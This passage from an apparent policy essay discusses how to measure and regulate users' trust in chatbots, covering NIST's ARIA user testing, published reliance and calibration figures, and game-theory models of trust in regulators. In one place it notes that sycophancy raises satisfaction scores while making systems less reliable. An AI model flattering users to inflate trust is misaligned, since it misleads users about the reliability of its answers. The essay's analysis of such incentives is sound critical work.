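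Separate frameworks for accuracy and user trust risk leaving nobody responsible for whether the two match. Y's provider could honestly report Y's accuracy under one framework and users' high trust under the other, but neither figure would show that users accept most of Y's wrong answers. Tropmann-Frick and colleagues instead propose keeping "trust" as a shared term that each discipline may define differently. This makes it easier for disciplines to work together but leaves open what to measure.

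### Testing with users before release

Bean and colleagues want policymakers and regulators to consider tests with real users as a foundation for judging chatbots before they are used in healthcare. Such tests would fit naturally into the conformity assessment. NIST has run similar tests, though not for legal approval. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. NIST tested them with fixed questions, with people who tried to make them fail, and with people who used them for ordinary tasks such as planning a meal.

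Users' opinions are hard to combine with other evidence. NIST (2025) published example scores from 0 to 10, where higher means more risk. For ordinary use of a meal planner, users' answers gave a score of 2.03 and trained annotators' labels gave 3.56. Users were also more favourable than annotators about a travel planner (1.67 against 3.06), but harsher about an application that was supposed to avoid revealing television plots (5.00 against 3.58). Users and annotators answered different questions, so the differences between their scores do not measure misplaced trust.

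For each application, the score for ordinary use is the average of the annotators' and users' scores. Including the users' scores lowered the meal planner's score from 3.56 to 2.80. Among other things, NIST asked users whether the information was helpful, accurate or satisfying. Favourable answers counted as lower risk, although they could equally have been a sign of over-reliance. NIST also asked whether users trusted the application, but left that answer out of these example scores.

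Cost and delay are weaker objections to user testing than they may seem. Bean and colleagues collected their data in less than eight weeks and paid participants £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total, although staff and doctors' time would add much more to the cost. The study was published 16 months after data collection ended, but a regulator would not have to wait for publication.

Deciding what to test is much harder. Regulators can learn little from ten medical scenarios about how people use the same chatbot for tax or divorce, and an update could change the results. They could concentrate on the riskiest uses and repeat the tests after major updates. But the conformity assessment does not cover most general chatbots, so adding user tests to it would miss many of the conversations that matter. NIST's own programme would not fill the gap, because the *ARIA Program Overview* rules out using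 the programme for oversight or certification.

### Publishing figures on reliance

Companies could instead publish how often users accept right and wrong answers. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) proposes trust profiles for particular fields and calls a single score too crude. A profile could show that users can usually tell whether a chatbot's code is right but often misjudge its medical advice.

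Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, go further and propose independent certification based on what happens to the people affected by a system. The Digital Trust Council, which published the proposal, has a stake in the idea, but the argument for independence is sensible. If disclosure is voluntary, companies have a reason to stay silent, because documenting their systems' faults gives material to competitors and to people who might sue them.

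Publishing a figure gives companies a reason to improve the figure instead of what it is supposed to measure. If the figure is stated trust, they can raise it with flattery. Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that sycophancy already improves satisfaction scores while making systems less reliable.

A calibration figure can be misused in the same way. Suppose Y's provider adds a general warning, and users now accept 75% of its right answers and 75% of its wrong ones. The gap between accuracy and acceptance falls from 15 points to zero, but the number of misjudged answers rises from 30 to 37.5 out of 100. Users accept 3.75 fewer wrong answers but reject 11.25 more right ones, which is an improvement only if accepting a wrong answer is more than three times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

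Publishing the two kinds of mistake separately would expose this trick. Outside testers could also keep their questions secret so that companies could not train a chatbot specifically to answer them. But the testers would still need answers that experts agree on, and companies would have little reason to improve whatever the tests left out.

### Trust that depends on regulators

Users could also base their trust on how well regulators do their job. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) explores this with evolutionary game theory, in which people copy strategies that have worked well for others. In the model, users choose whether to trust and adopt an AI system, companies choose whether to pay for safety, and regulators choose whether to pay for enforcement.

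In the basic model, a regulator's gain from enforcing the rules, compared with neglecting them, is

−c − x(1 − y)v

Here *c* is the cost of regulating, *x* the share of users who trust, *y* the share of companies that comply, and *v* the cost of punishing a company that doesn't. Neither term can be positive, so a regulator never gains from enforcement. Fines for unsafe companies do not help, because no regulator has a reason to impose them.

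The result changes if users trust AI only when its regulator has a good reputation. Regulators in the model receive funding, *b*, only when users adopt AI, so neglect now costs them that funding. If all companies comply, the gain from enforcement becomes

bx − c

In Alalawi and colleagues' examples, *b* is 4. When all users trust on this condition, a regulator gains 3.5 by enforcing the rules if enforcement costs 0.5, but loses 1 if it costs 5. Conditional trust can therefore sustain enforcement and safe products only when regulation is cheap. Rewarding regulators for catching unsafe companies is less stable. Once companies comply, there are none left to catch, so regulators may relax enforcement and unsafe products may return.

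The model assumes that users know how good each regulator is, but few people probably know which authority supervises their chatbot, let alone how well it does so. The people who responded to the seal in Wischnewski and colleagues' study trusted its issuer, but perhaps for reasons unrelated to the issuer's performance. The model also assumes that regulators' funding depends on the adoption of AI, which is seldom true of public authorities. It only shows what could follow if these conditions held.

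In *Trust or Check?*, an overlapping team (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) later criticised such models for treating trust as the decision to adopt AI, and defined it instead as checking less often. In one strategy, a user checks every round until the system has been safe for a set number of rounds, then checks only occasionally. A user who checks the first 10 of 100 rounds and a tenth of the rest makes about 19 checks.

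In this model, AI becomes both safe and widely used only if penalties for unsafe products exceed the extra cost of making them safe, and if checking is easy enough for users to keep doing it at least occasionally. If users stop checking, companies can shift more and more risk onto them. Bashir and colleagues therefore want policymakers to ensure that checking stays easy.

A check of the model shows whether the company has behaved safely. A user who looks up a legal citation from a chatbot learns only whether that citation is real, and may find nothing wrong with a chatbot that gives dangerous advice about medicines.
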